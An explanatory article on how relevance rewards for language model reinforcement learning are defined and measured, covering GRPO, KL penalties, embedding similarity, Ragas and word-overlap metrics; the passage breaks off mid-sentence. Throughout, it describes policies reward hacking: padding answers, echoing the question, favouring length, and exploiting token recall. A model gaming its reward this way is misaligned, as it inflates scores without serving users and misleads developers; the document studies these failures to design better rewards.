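# Reward signals for answer relevance in language model training and how they are measured

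## What is a relevant answer, and how does a reward teach a model to give one?

In language model training, a reward is a number that rates one of the model's answers. Developers first train the model to predict text, which makes it fluent but not reliably useful. The model then answers questions, and developers rate the answers and adjust the model to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. This second stage is a form of reinforcement learning, and the model being trained is called the policy. The policy's behavior depends on what the reward measures, so a relevance reward should measure only how well an answer addresses the question.

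### Relevance and its neighbours

The philosopher Paul Grice included "be relevant" among his maxims of conversation. The notes on *The Gricean maxims* define a relevant statement more precisely, as one that answers all or part of the question under discussion. Relevance can also be treated as a matter of degree, meaning how fully an answer addresses the question.

A relevant answer can still be false. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) give the example of a model that is asked "Does water boil quicker at high altitudes?" and answers that it takes longer. The sentence addresses the question but is wrong, and they score it +0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for factuality.

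Completeness is also different from relevance. *Demo: Guide-RAG* (2025), a study of a system that answers questions about long COVID, illustrates its grading criteria with the question "What are the benefits and drawbacks of nuclear energy?" Under these criteria, an answer about nuclear bombs is irrelevant unless it connects them to power generation, and an answer that lists only benefits is incomplete. Four invented answers to the same question each have one quality but lack another.

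| Has | Lacks | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Correctness | "Reactors run day and night, but they emit more carbon dioxide than coal plants." |
| Correctness | Relevance | "A single nuclear bomb can destroy a city." |
| Completeness | Correctness | "Plants are cheap to build and cannot melt down; the drawbacks are heavy carbon emissions and waste that stays dangerous for a week." |
| Overall helpfulness | Completeness | "You get steady low-carbon power in exchange for high building costs and long-lived waste." |

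Grading instructions differ in what they count as relevance. *OpeNLGauge* (2025), a metric for generated text, separates relevance from correctness, completeness and conciseness, and ties it to the question asked. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) leaves factuality out of answer relevance but penalizes incomplete or redundant answers. The relevance prompt in *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences over long answers, combines coverage of the question's main points with a penalty for excess information. In *WinSyn* (2026), a language model splits the answer into statements, labels each one relevant or superfluous (a true statement can be superfluous), and divides the number of relevant statements by the total.

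The clearest distinction is between digression and omission. A digression lowers relevance because it does not address the question, whereas a missing point makes the answer incomplete. A wordy sentence that stays on the question lacks brevity, which Grice put under a separate maxim, manner.

Definitions of relevance differ on how to treat refusals. *WinSyn* counts "I don't know" as trivially relevant, though perhaps incomplete, while *EmbGen* (2026), which grades relevance as strong, adequate or weak, usually grades a refusal as weak. The difference matters little in an evaluation that also scores completeness. It could matter a great deal in training, because a policy rewarded only for relevance as *WinSyn* defines it could get the maximum reward by declining every question.

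Overall helpfulness combines all of these qualities with others. Raters for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a set of human judgements of model answers, rate correctness together with completeness, then clarity, complexity and verbosity, and finally overall helpfulness. They do not rate relevance separately, so a reward based on the overall rating can rise for reasons unrelated to the question.

### Open-ended and closed-ended questions

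A closed-ended question, such as "How many movies are in the Fast and Furious franchise?", is one whose acceptable answers all have the same content. Open-ended questions, such as "How can I make a good first impression?", have many different good answers. Both examples come from *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (Kim and Seo, 2024). Kim and Seo used the language model GPT-4 to sort their training questions into the two types. They checked 100 of its decisions by hand and agreed with about 83%, so the boundary between the types is blurry.

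A reference answer, which developers store with the question and treat as good, is more useful for some types of question than others. An answer to the film question is wrong if it contradicts the reference, assuming the reference is up to date. But an answer about first impressions can differ completely from the reference and be just as good, because the reference is only one of very many good answers.

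### The training loop

Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, describe question answering as reinforcement learning with a single step. The policy $\pi$ receives a question $x$, produces an answer $y$, and collects one reward $R(x,y)$. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward over the questions in the dataset:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(x,y)\right]$$

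A common form of the loop goes like this:

1. The policy samples several answers to the same question.
2. The reward function gives each answer a number.
3. The training program subtracts an average from each number. The difference is the answer's advantage.
4. The program adjusts the policy so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. The next question follows.

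In *Lecture 3* of his course on training with human feedback, Nathan Lambert gives an example of four answers with rewards of 0.8, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5. He calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the other three from its own. The best answer gets an advantage of +0.333 and the worst gets −0.333, while the answer with 0.6 gets +0.067 and the one with 0.5 gets −0.067. Training therefore makes the answer with 0.5 slightly less likely, although 0.5 might look like a decent score. Adding a point to all four rewards would leave the advantages unchanged, since they depend only on the differences between the rewards.

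Much of this training uses one of two algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) limits how far one batch of answers can shift the policy and trains a second network to predict the expected reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps the limit but drops the second network. Instead, it compares each answer with a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation.

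That division magnifies differences in relevance scores, noise included, even when the scores differ by only a few hundredths. Under GRPO, the advantages in Lambert's example are about +1.39, −1.39, +0.28 and −0.28. Rewards of 0.80, 0.75, 0.78 and 0.77 would yield the same four advantages. GRPO also applies one advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer. If an answer with one good sentence and three digressions scores above its group's average, the digressions become more likely along with the good sentence.

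Recipes for training on human feedback usually add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. For a single answer, the reward after the penalty is

$$R(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, hence the name KL penalty. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, derives the policy that does best under it: take the starting model's probability for each answer, multiply by $\exp(R/\beta)$, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the starting model finds two answers equally likely and their rewards are 0.8 and 0.3. With $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy makes the first about 1.65 times as likely as the second. With $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is about 148.

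The penalty is becoming less common. Lambert notes that the 2026 recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3 omit it, and he connects the trend to rewards that a program can verify, which are much harder to exploit than learned ones. No program can verify relevance to an open-ended question in this way, so the case for keeping the penalty is stronger here. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also supports keeping it, because the policy is more likely to lose existing abilities without it. The penalty is still imprecise, since it may be very small for a fluent digression if the starting model already assigns such sentences a high probability.

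### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Several relevance rewards rest on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, produced by a model whose training places texts of similar meaning close together. Cosine similarity measures closeness by the angle between two such lists:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The formula multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the total by the magnitude of each list. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the result is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), which are at right angles, it is 0. Results range from −1 to 1.

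Es and colleagues use the cosine in their relevance metric. Kim and Seo use only its numerator, the dot product, so the vectors' magnitudes also affect the score. In *OpenREAD* (2025), which trains a model for autonomous driving, part of the reward is the cosine between the model's answer and a reference answer. Closeness in meaning is an imperfect stand-in for relevance, because a paraphrase of a question is very close to it in meaning but doesn't answer it.

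### Reward hacking and length bias

Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. It requires no intent from the policy. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) attributes the gains to omissions and artifacts in the measured objective, and repeated updates will exploit these if doing so raises the reward. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert explains that real quality usually improves early in training and then declines while the reward keeps rising. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) measured the effect by using one fixed reward model in place of human judges and training policies against imitations of it.

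Length is the standard example. Kim and Seo trained a policy on a reward equal to the number of words divided by 100. They measured quality with a strong reward model, whose scores rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell. Average answer length rose from 126 tokens before this training to 351, and the share of sentences that GPT-4 judged relevant to the question fell from 85.9% to 76.5%. The strong reward model could be wrong, but the drop in relevant sentences also suggests that the answers got worse.

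Even sophisticated scores can show length bias, the tendency to rise with the length of an answer, whatever its content. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes this bias as common in reward models, which learn to score answers from preferences or ratings. *BiasReducer* (2026) separates it from verbosity bias, a preference for needless detail or repetition. Lambert links length bias to the people behind the data, since average users prefer longer answers, which read as more thorough and trustworthy.

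Longer answers don't always indicate a problem, though. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), training against a reward model on mathematical questions produced answers averaging 400 tokens, while training on open-ended chat produced answers averaging 729 tokens on the same test prompts. Correcting for style lowered the win rates of the policies with open-ended training by 2.4 to 2.9 points but left the ranking of the policies unchanged, so length explained some of their advantage but not all of it.

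One way to stop a reward from favoring long answers is to subtract a penalty for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Bias Substitution*, using GRPO on a small Llama model. The answers got shorter, but they also became overconfident and less accurate on free-form factual questions. The penalty caused both problems, since neither appeared in runs without it. With length penalized, training pushed the model toward sounding certain instead.

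### Five answers to one question

For the earlier open-ended question, "How can I make a good first impression?", the reference answer might be "Arrive on time, dress for the occasion, smile, and look people in the eye when you greet them." Here are five candidate answers.

- **A, short and apt.** "Be punctual, wear something suitable, and greet people with a smile and eye contact."
- **B, apt but padded.** "Be on time, smile, and look people in the eye. Handshakes already appear on Greek carvings from the fifth century BC. The quartz clock dates from 1927. Eye colour depends mostly on melanin."
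- **C, a good answer to a nearby question.** "Keep your CV to two pages, put your latest job first, and match your wording to the advert."
- **D, apt but unlike the reference.** "Ask about something the other person cares about, listen to the reply, and use their name when you say goodbye."
- **E, fluent and generic.** "It depends on your situation. Think about your goals, prepare well, stay positive, and learn from each attempt."

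A relevance reward should give A and D the highest scores, equal or nearly equal. B should score lower than they do because half of it is about something else, but higher than C and E because it does answer the question. C is sound advice for someone who wants to write a CV, but it answers a different question. *HARVE* (2026), which aims to make reward models harder to exploit, classifies strong answers to a different prompt as "off-topic hacking". E is so generic that it would suit someone learning the violin equally well, and *EmbGen* lists generic commentary among the things that earn a weak grade.

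A score that gives too little weight to the question can rate C and E too highly, but a careful reader who keeps the question in mind would quickly judge both correctly. B and D are harder to score. B contains nearly everything in A, so it passes a check for good advice, and any length bias raises its score. Even the size of the deduction depends on what counts as a statement. Under the counting rule in *WinSyn*, B scores 0.5 if each piece of advice is a statement and 0.25 if each sentence is. D shares no advice with the reference, so it will get a low score for agreement with the reference, although most good answers to an open-ended question differ from any single reference in the same way. The remedies conflict, because penalising whatever is absent from the reference discourages B's padding but also lowers D's score, while a looser comparison that accepts D may accept the padding too.

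*Sailing by the Stars* (Xiaobao Wu, 2025), a survey of learning from rewards, broadly divides the sources of reward into human and automated feedback. For relevance, there are five sources to consider: the question, which a program can compare with the answer; a reference answer; human feedback, which a reward model learns to predict; an LLM judge, meaning a general language model instructed to grade answers; and a rubric, meaning a list of criteria written by a person or a model, often for a single question.

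## Can relevance be scored from the question and the answer alone?

A relevance reward needs the least data when it is computed from the question and the answer alone. Two methods do this without a reference answer or preference data. One multiplies the embedding of the question by the embedding of the answer. In the other, a language model writes questions that the answer would fit, and a program measures how similar they are to the real question. Both can detect an off-topic answer, but they also give high scores to some on-topic answers that say nothing useful.

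### Multiplying two embeddings

Kim and Seo call the product query relevance. If $M$ is the embedding model, the score of answer $y$ to question $x$ is

$$Q(x,y) = M(x) \cdot M(y)$$

$M$ was Contriever, an embedding model built for search, which matches queries with passages. Search has a lower standard than question answering, because a search result only has to be about the right subject. The user will look for the answer in it.

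An answer that copies the question is the clearest example of the loophole. The two embeddings are identical, so the score is their squared magnitude. That isn't always the maximum, but it is likely to be higher than the score of a real answer, which has to contain words that the question lacks.

A single embedding for the whole answer also hides where a digression is. Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models*, propose a version for banks that works sentence by sentence. It takes each of the answer's $k$ sentences, finds the most similar sentence in the question, and averages the results:

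$$S(x,y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \max_{j}\, \cos(a_i, q_j)$$

Here $a_i$ and $q_j$ are the embeddings of sentences in the answer and the question. For the padded answer B, the average combines the scores of one relevant sentence and three irrelevant ones. Sudjianto and colleagues also suggest using the minimum instead of the average when every part of the answer has to be relevant. B's score would then be that of its worst sentence, perhaps the one about the quartz clock. The minimum would be harsh as a reward, because adding good sentences could never raise it, and a single useful sentence that shares little vocabulary with the question could give the whole answer a low score.

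Their framework then fits the scores to human labels, for example with a logistic curve that turns a raw score into the probability that a person would call the answer relevant. This calibration helps a bank choose a threshold, but it can't correct a wrong ranking, because a rising curve leaves the order of the answers unchanged. If the CV advice in C outranks the apt but unusual advice in D before calibration, it still will afterwards.

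### Guessing the question from the answer

Es and colleagues avoid comparing a question with an answer, which are different kinds of text, by comparing questions with questions. They designed Ragas (often written RAGAS) to evaluate systems that retrieve documents before answering, but its relevance score doesn't use the documents. The calculation has three steps:

1. A language model receives the answer, but not the question, and writes $n$ questions that the answer would fit.
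2. An embedding model converts these questions and the real one into embeddings.
3. A program calculates the cosine between each written question and the real one, and averages the results.

If $x$ is the real question and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the written ones, the score is

$$AR = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos\big(M(x), M(x_i)\big)$$

Suppose a model writes three questions for answer A, which is short and apt, and three for answer B. The similarities are invented for illustration.

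| Answer | Question written by the model | Similarity to the real question |
|---|---|---|
| A | "How can I make a good impression when I meet someone?" | 0.93 |
| A | "How should I behave at a first meeting?" | 0.88 |
| A | "What should I do when I greet new people?" | 0.83 |
| B | "What are some tips and facts about greeting people?" | 0.72 |
| B | "How should I greet someone, and where do handshakes come from?" | 0.66 |
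| B | "What is the history of handshakes and clocks?" | 0.42 |

A scores (0.93 + 0.88 + 0.83)/3 = 0.88, and B scores (0.72 + 0.66 + 0.42)/3 = 0.60. B scores lower because its digressions show up in the generated questions, as intended. But the score also depends on which questions the model happens to generate. If it had generated the first of B's questions twice and the last one not at all, B would have scored 0.70. That is a large change from chance alone, and GRPO would train the policy on it as if it were a difference in quality.

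The computation also adds up during training. If each question has eight answers and the model writes three questions for each answer, it must write 24 questions to score one group of answers.

### Masking the words that question and answer share

An answer can get a high Ragas score just by repeating the question's key terms. Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) noticed this in *SCORE* while evaluating answers about natural hazards and infrastructure. They wrote 1,412 questions from templates, such as one about the critical vulnerabilities of a type of infrastructure to a hazard in a particular place. If the question is about the electrical grid, hurricanes and Miami, the answer "Miami's electrical grid has a long history with hurricanes" doesn't name any vulnerability, but a question generated from it will probably contain all three terms and so resemble the real question.

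Their remedy is to have a language model replace the domain-specific terms in the answer with placeholders before another step writes the questions. "Electrical grid" becomes INFRASTRUCTURE, for example. The formula stays the same, with five questions written from the masked answer:

$$\tilde{R}(x,y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos\big(M(x), M(\tilde{x}_i)\big)$$

After masking, the Miami sentence would lead to questions about a history of some hazard, which are further from a question about vulnerabilities. The score now depends more on what the answer says about its subject. But masking also removes evidence that an answer is about the wrong hazard or the wrong city. With placeholders, an answer about wildfires in San Diego could look just like one about hurricanes in Miami.

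Masking doesn't stop generic answers from scoring well either. Shomee and colleagues compared answers by GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5. The two had nearly equal relevance when scored by GPT-4o (0.69 and 0.68), and Gemini was ahead by 0.83 to 0.73 when scored by a small Qwen model. Yet GPT-4o's answers were more specific. Gemini's answers also changed less when the researchers changed the hazard or place in the question, which they attribute to a tendency to be generic. They conclude that higher relevance doesn't necessarily mean a better answer.

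They also tried a reranker, a search model that reads the question and the answer together and outputs a score. By removing one point at a time from an answer and scoring it again, they estimated how much each point contributes:

$$\Delta_i = R(x,y) - R(x,y_{-i})$$

where $y_{-i}$ is the answer without point $i$. If the score rises when the sentence about the quartz clock disappears from B, then $\Delta_i$ for that sentence is negative. This could show a developer which sentence is the digression, something that a score for the whole answer can't do. Shomee and colleagues used it to put the most relevant points first, and did not train a policy on it.

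### High scores for bad answers

The reply "You would like to know how to make a good first impression" contains no advice, but it would score very well under both methods. Its embedding is close to the question's, and a model that has to guess the question from the reply will guess it almost word for word. Masking might help if it removed "first impression", but it is much harder to decide which words belong to the domain in everyday questions than in questions about hurricanes.

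A relevant answer can also score low. If someone asks how many films there are in the Fast and Furious franchise and the answer is only "Eleven", a model that sees only the answer might write a question about the number of players in a football team. The score would then be low whether or not the number is right. Repeating the question in the answer ("There are eleven films in the Fast and Furious franchise") would fix this, so training a policy on the Ragas score would reward it for beginning every answer that way. A little of this repetition is harmless, but it raises the reward without making the answer more relevant.

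Open-ended questions make the guessing even harder, because one good answer can fit many questions. D, which advises showing interest and listening, answers the question about first impressions well, but it answers "How can I be a better listener?" and "How do I get on with my colleagues?" equally well. A model that sees only D cannot determine which of these the user asked. The method estimates the probability of the question given the answer, whereas relevance is how well the answer addresses the question. When an answer would fit many questions, that probability can be low even though the answer is relevant.

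As a result, C may score higher than D. The CV advice could easily lead a model to write "How can my CV make a good impression on employers?", which shares its most distinctive words with the real question. Nothing in D suggests a question about impressions. The direct product of embeddings has a similar weakness, since CVs and first impressions often appear together in texts about job applications. E, the generic answer, probably falls in the middle, because it fits so many questions that the model will write vague ones, and these are moderately close to almost any question.

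### Agreement with human judgments

Es and colleagues first tested Ragas on a small set of 50 Wikipedia pages. They had ChatGPT write a question about each page and collected two answers to every question. Two people judged which answer was more relevant, and they agreed about 90% of the time. Ragas scores matched their choice in 78% of cases. ChatGPT matched it in 52% of cases when it graded each answer from 0 to 10, and in 40% when it chose between the two answers directly, which is below the 50% expected by chance.

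These figures are more limited evidence about relevance than they seem, because Es and colleagues produced the weaker answers by instructing ChatGPT to answer "in an incomplete manner". The test therefore mainly measured whether the score could detect omissions. It included no deliberate digressions or good answers to a different question.

In *ARES*, Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing for irrelevance. They built mock systems with a known share of bad answers, taken from elsewhere on the same Wikipedia page or from an unrelated page. The small classifiers they trained to judge relevance were on average 14.4 percentage points more accurate than Ragas. Unlike Ragas, the classifiers processed the question and the answer together.

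Direct grading has since improved a great deal. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Low-Resource Languages*, compared the same three approaches using Gemini models as graders. Each pair of answers had one complete answer and one that was deliberately evasive or partial. On the English questions, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people 84% of the time using the Ragas method, 89% when it graded each answer directly, and 92% when it chose between the two. Choosing between the answers beat the Ragas method in five of the six combinations of model and language. Some of the gaps are small, the Romanian set has only 100 questions, and Gemini also wrote the test answers, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. But the results remove the main argument for the Ragas method in 2023, that a language model couldn't judge relevance well if you simply asked it to.

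Agreement is much weaker when none of the answers has been made bad on purpose. Shomee and colleagues collected two human ratings of relevance, from 1 to 10, for each of 50 answers. The rank correlation between the human ratings and the automated score was 0.33 with GPT-4o and 0.32 with Qwen, while the correlation between the two human ratings was only 0.22. Because the human ratings agreed so little with each other, the low correlations are not strong evidence against the score, but a reward with this level of support might not reliably tell two reasonable answers apart. In *ragR*, Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026) report better results for their own version of the Ragas metrics. Its aggregate scores were generally close to the judgments of two annotators across three document collections.

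The absolute score means little because it depends on the embedding model. In *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain*, Roychowdhury, Soman and colleagues (2024) used the same language model with four embedding models. When the system had retrieved the right document, average relevance ranged from 0.55 to 0.90 across the four. They also found that some of the questions the language model wrote were wrong or were trivial paraphrases, and noted that many embedding models give high similarities even between random sentences.

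Under GRPO, a constant offset between embedding models would not matter, but a narrow range of scores might. The embedding model whose scores averaged 0.90 had a standard deviation of only 0.04 across questions. If scores for answers to a single question vary as little, much of the difference that GRPO magnifies could be noise.

None of these scores measures whether an answer is true. When the telecom system retrieved the wrong document, factual correctness fell from 0.77 to 0.24, but relevance only fell from 0.78 to 0.74. This is mostly correct behavior for a relevance measure, but it would be dangerous if relevance were the only reward. *A Comparative Study of Language Models for Khmer Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering* (Ros, Pov and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap when comparing five models. Llama-SEA-LION had the second-highest relevance (0.831) and the lowest factual correctness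 (0.217). Ros, Pov and colleagues recommend treating the relevance score as a relative signal.

These recent studies all use the Ragas method to evaluate finished systems, not to train them. Some researchers reconstruct the question while training a reward model, but that is a different use of the idea.

### Training on query relevance

The experiment by Kim and Seo is older, from the era of Llama 2 and GPT-4, but it shows what happens when a policy learns from query relevance. They wanted to find out whether a few simple, readable features could replace a reward model trained on preferences. Their reward has four ingredients:

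- **Length**, $L(y)$: the word count divided by 100, as in the length-only run described earlier.
- **Variety**, $V(y)$: the number of different three-word sequences divided by the number of all three-word sequences. It falls when the answer repeats itself.
- **Query relevance**, $Q(x,y)$: the product of embeddings above.
- **Reference relevance**, $A(y^*,y) = M(y^*) \cdot M(y)$: the same product, but with a reference answer $y^*$ in place of the question.

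The full version uses a different formula for each type of question:

$$R = \begin{cases} L(y)\,V(y)\,Q(x,y) & \text{if the question is open-ended} \\ V(y)\,F\big(A(y^*,y)\big) & \text{if it is closed-ended} \end{cases}$$

$F$ rescales reference relevance to the range of the length term, so both types of question produce rewards of similar size. Closed-ended answers earn no reward for length. Kim and Seo multiplied the reward's components so that a low score on one would reduce the effect of the others, and this worked slightly better than adding them.

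They trained policies with PPO and a KL penalty for up to 5,000 steps, using questions from the Anthropic-HH and AlpacaFarm datasets. At checkpoints every 500 steps, they generated answers to 805 test instructions and scored them twice, once with the reward used in training and once with a strong reward model, StarlingRM-34B, as the "gold" standard. They counted a reward as successful if the two scores rose together, which they measured with Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 if both scores put the checkpoints in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. With about ten checkpoints, a correlation of 0.99 means that only one neighboring pair was out of order.

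Kim and Seo also reported the share of relevant sentences. GPT-4 marked a sentence as irrelevant if it went off-topic or included information unrelated to the question. In the table, HH stands for Anthropic-HH and AF for AlpacaFarm. The last column shows the AlpacaFarm policies' scores on 119 other language tasks, measured by word overlap with reference answers (ROUGE-L).

| Reward | Correlation with gold, HH | Correlation with gold, AF | Relevant sentences, HH | Relevant sentences, AF | Other tasks, AF |
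|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 85.9% | 88.2% | 34.9 |
| Length | −0.66 | −0.58 | 76.5% | 64.5% | 7.4 |
| Length × variety | 0.05 | 0.63 | 81.6% | 81.3% | 13.1 |
| Length × variety × query relevance | 0.86 | 0.86 | 84.8% | 84.8% | 22.6 |
| Full version, by question type | 0.99 | 0.97 | 85.1% | 86.4% | 34.9 |

Adding query relevance made the reward correlate much more closely with the gold score, especially on Anthropic-HH, where the correlation rose from 0.05 to 0.86. It also raised the share of relevant sentences, but no version got that share above the starting model's. Query relevance limited the damage from the length term, but these figures don't show that it made the policy more relevant than it was before training. On AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to a fixed set of baseline answers 41.6% of the time without query relevance and 41.5% with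 it.

The formula can reward padding. A has 14 words and B has 33, and neither repeats a three-word sequence, so B would earn the higher reward unless its query relevance were less than 42% of A's. A policy could also score well on length, variety and query relevance by restating the question in a dozen different ways. The rising gold scores suggest that the policies didn't go that far in 5,000 steps. In longer runs with stronger starting models, both scores mostly stopped improving after about 5,000 steps, or 2,000 for the larger model.

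Kim and Seo also tried query relevance on its own. It failed to raise the gold score, and the trend resembled the one for length alone, so the correlation of 0.86 can only be credited to the two combined. They take this to mean that answers have to be long enough as well as on-topic. The likely reason is that the length term forces the policy to produce some content, and without it the policy can increase the product of embeddings by echoing the question. They show no sample answers from this run to confirm this. Length bias in the gold model could also explain part of the result, but only up to a point, since its scores eventually fell in the length-only run.

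The last column of the table shows that the score on other tasks fell from 34.9 to 22.6 when every question was treated as open-ended, without separate formulas. Some of this drop may reflect longer answers, since extra words reduce the overlap with a short reference. But the answers also got worse in ways that length can't explain. Asked for three antonyms of "laureating", the policy without separate formulas produced a long list that included "honoring" and "praising", which are closer to synonyms. These words are near the question in meaning, so query relevance doesn't penalize them. The policy with separate formulas gave three words, "denigrating, disparaging, belittling".

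Using separate formulas eliminated the loss, but GPT-4's preference for the answers dropped from 41.5% to 37.2%. When Kim and Seo assigned the question types at random as a control, the score on other tasks was 28.4, so sorting the questions correctly made a difference. Training directly on the gold model did worse than either, at 17.3. The full version produced better policies on some chat benchmarks than UltraRM-13B, a reward model trained on preferences, despite being worse at predicting which of two answers people prefer.

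This success depended on information from outside the question and the answer: GPT-4's question labels and a reference answer for every closed-ended question. For open-ended questions, the reward was length times variety times query relevance, so a long answer that echoed the question could still score well.

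## What is rewarded when a formula compares an answer with a reference answer?

For closed-ended questions, Kim and Seo scored an answer by its similarity to a reference answer rather than to the question. Many other rewards depend on a reference. These rewards take little compute and can be quite accurate for short factual questions, but they are less reliable for open-ended ones.

### Counting shared words

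Exact match is the strictest comparison. *O²-Searcher* (Mei, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses it to train a model that searches for information before it answers. On a closed-ended question, the model earns 1 if its answer is identical to the reference, ignoring capitalization, and 0 otherwise. If the reference is "eleven", then "Eleven" earns 1, while "11" and "There are eleven films" earn 0. This strictness does little harm for short facts, because a model can learn to give bare answers. On an open-ended question, nearly every answer would earn 0, and GRPO provides no learning signal when all the answers in a group earn the same reward.

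Token overlap gives partial credit. Suppose the answer has $a$ words, the reference has $r$, and they share $m$, with each occurrence of a word counted once. Precision is the share of the answer's words that match, recall is the share of the reference's words that match, and F1 combines the two:

$$P = \frac{m}{a}, \qquad R = \frac{m}{r}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2m}{a+r}$$

ROUGE-L, a metric from research on summarization, also accounts for word order. It replaces $m$ with the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

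Short versions of the earlier examples are enough to calculate both by hand:

- **Reference:** "Arrive on time, smile, and look people in the eye."
- **A, short and apt:** "Be punctual, and greet people with a smile and eye contact."
- **D, apt but unlike the reference:** "Ask about the other person, listen, and use their name."

The table also includes the padded answer B at its full length of 33 words.

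| Answer | Words | Shared with reference | Precision | Recall | F1 | Longest common subsequence | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 4 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 3 | 0.29 |
| D | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.10 |
| B | 33 | 9 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 9 | 0.42 |

A gives the same advice as the reference but scores only 0.38, because "punctual" doesn't match "on time". Its ROUGE-L score is even lower because it mentions the smile after the people. D shares only the words "the" and "and" with the reference, so its score has nothing to do with its advice. B discusses handshakes and quartz clocks, but it scores higher than both A and D because its first sentence uses the reference's wording. The bad advice "Arrive late, and never look people in the eye" would score higher than all three, with 0.74 on both measures.

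### Comparing meanings

BERTScore replaces identical words with similar ones. A language model produces an embedding for every token in both texts, and because the embedding depends on the surrounding words, "punctual" and "on time" can end up close together. If $u_i$ are the embeddings of the answer's tokens and $v_j$ those of the reference's, then

$$P = \frac{1}{a}\sum_{i=1}^{a} \max_j \cos(u_i, v_j), \qquad R = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{j=1}^{r} \max_i \cos(u_i, v_j)$$

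and F1 combines them as before. This should help A a great deal. It helps D much less, since nothing in the reference means "listen".

A simpler method computes one embedding for the whole answer and one for the whole reference, then takes their cosine similarity. It also tolerates paraphrase, but like the comparison with the question, it measures how close the two texts are in subject and doesn't show where the answer digresses.

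For open-ended questions, Mei and colleagues compare individual points instead. Their policy has to write its answer as a list of key findings, and the reference is a list too. The reward takes four steps:

1. An embedding model converts every finding in both lists into an embedding.
2. A program calculates the cosine between each finding in the answer and each one in the reference.
3. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total similarity, and the program discards pairs below a threshold.
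4. Precision is the number of remaining pairs divided by the number of findings in the answer. Recall divides by the number in the reference, and the reward is F1.

The original reference about first impressions has four pieces of advice: arrive on time, dress for the occasion, smile, and make eye contact. If the embeddings match paraphrases correctly, all four points in the full version of A match the reference, and A scores 1. B has three points that match and three facts that don't, so its precision is 0.5, its recall 0.75 and its F1 0.6. D scores 0. A now correctly ranks above B, whereas word overlap ranked B above A.

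Mei and colleagues add a diversity reward for search queries that differ from each other in meaning. A separate format reward discourages near-duplicate findings within one answer. Neither reward helps an answer that differs from the reference, such as D.

A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 240 open-ended questions and 1,200 closed-ended ones reached an F1 of 0.224 on 60 new open-ended questions. The best of the larger models, which had instructions and the same search tools but not this training, reached 0.101. F1 was also the training reward, so a large gain is unsurprising. When a language model judged whether findings were equivalent, the lead was smaller, 0.435 to 0.352. The trained model had also been trained against references from the same source, so part of its lead may come from learning what those references usually look like.

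### The assumption about the reference

None of these formulas takes the question as an input. Using them to reward relevance assumes that the reference is relevant and that any answer resembling it is too. This is often reasonable, because an answer with the same content as a relevant one is also relevant.

But training also relies on the reverse, that an answer unlike the reference is less relevant. This is nearly true for closed-ended questions once the comparison allows for differences in wording, but it is false for open-ended ones, and GRPO trains the policy on the error. If A, B and D formed one group, their mean F1 would be 0.33. D would get a negative advantage, so the policy would become less likely to recommend listening to people. B would get the largest positive advantage, which would also reinforce its facts about clocks.

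### Padding and brevity

Suppose an answer gets one more word, which has probability $p$ of matching a word in the reference that the answer hasn't matched yet. Recall rises on average whenever $p$ is above zero, because extra words never lower it. Precision rises only if $p$ is greater than the current precision. For F1, the comparison is

$$\frac{2(m+p)}{a+1+r} > \frac{2m}{a+r} \quad \text{exactly when} \quad p > \frac{m}{a+r} = \frac{F_1}{2}$$

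Rewarding recall therefore encourages padding without limit, while rewarding precision encourages short answers. The one-word answer "Smile" has perfect precision, so adding words can only lower its score or leave it unchanged. F1 falls between the two, but it discourages padding least when scores are low, as they usually are for open-ended questions. At D's score of 0.20, adding a word raises the expected score if the word has more than a 10% chance of matching, and many common words would.

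In *MASKSEARCH*, Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025) trained search agents on questions with short answers and tried three rewards on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The first reward was token recall, which the policy learned to exploit by adding a lot of irrelevant material, and its responses became much longer.

The second reward subtracted a penalty for length. If $y$ is the answer and $y^*$ the reference, it was

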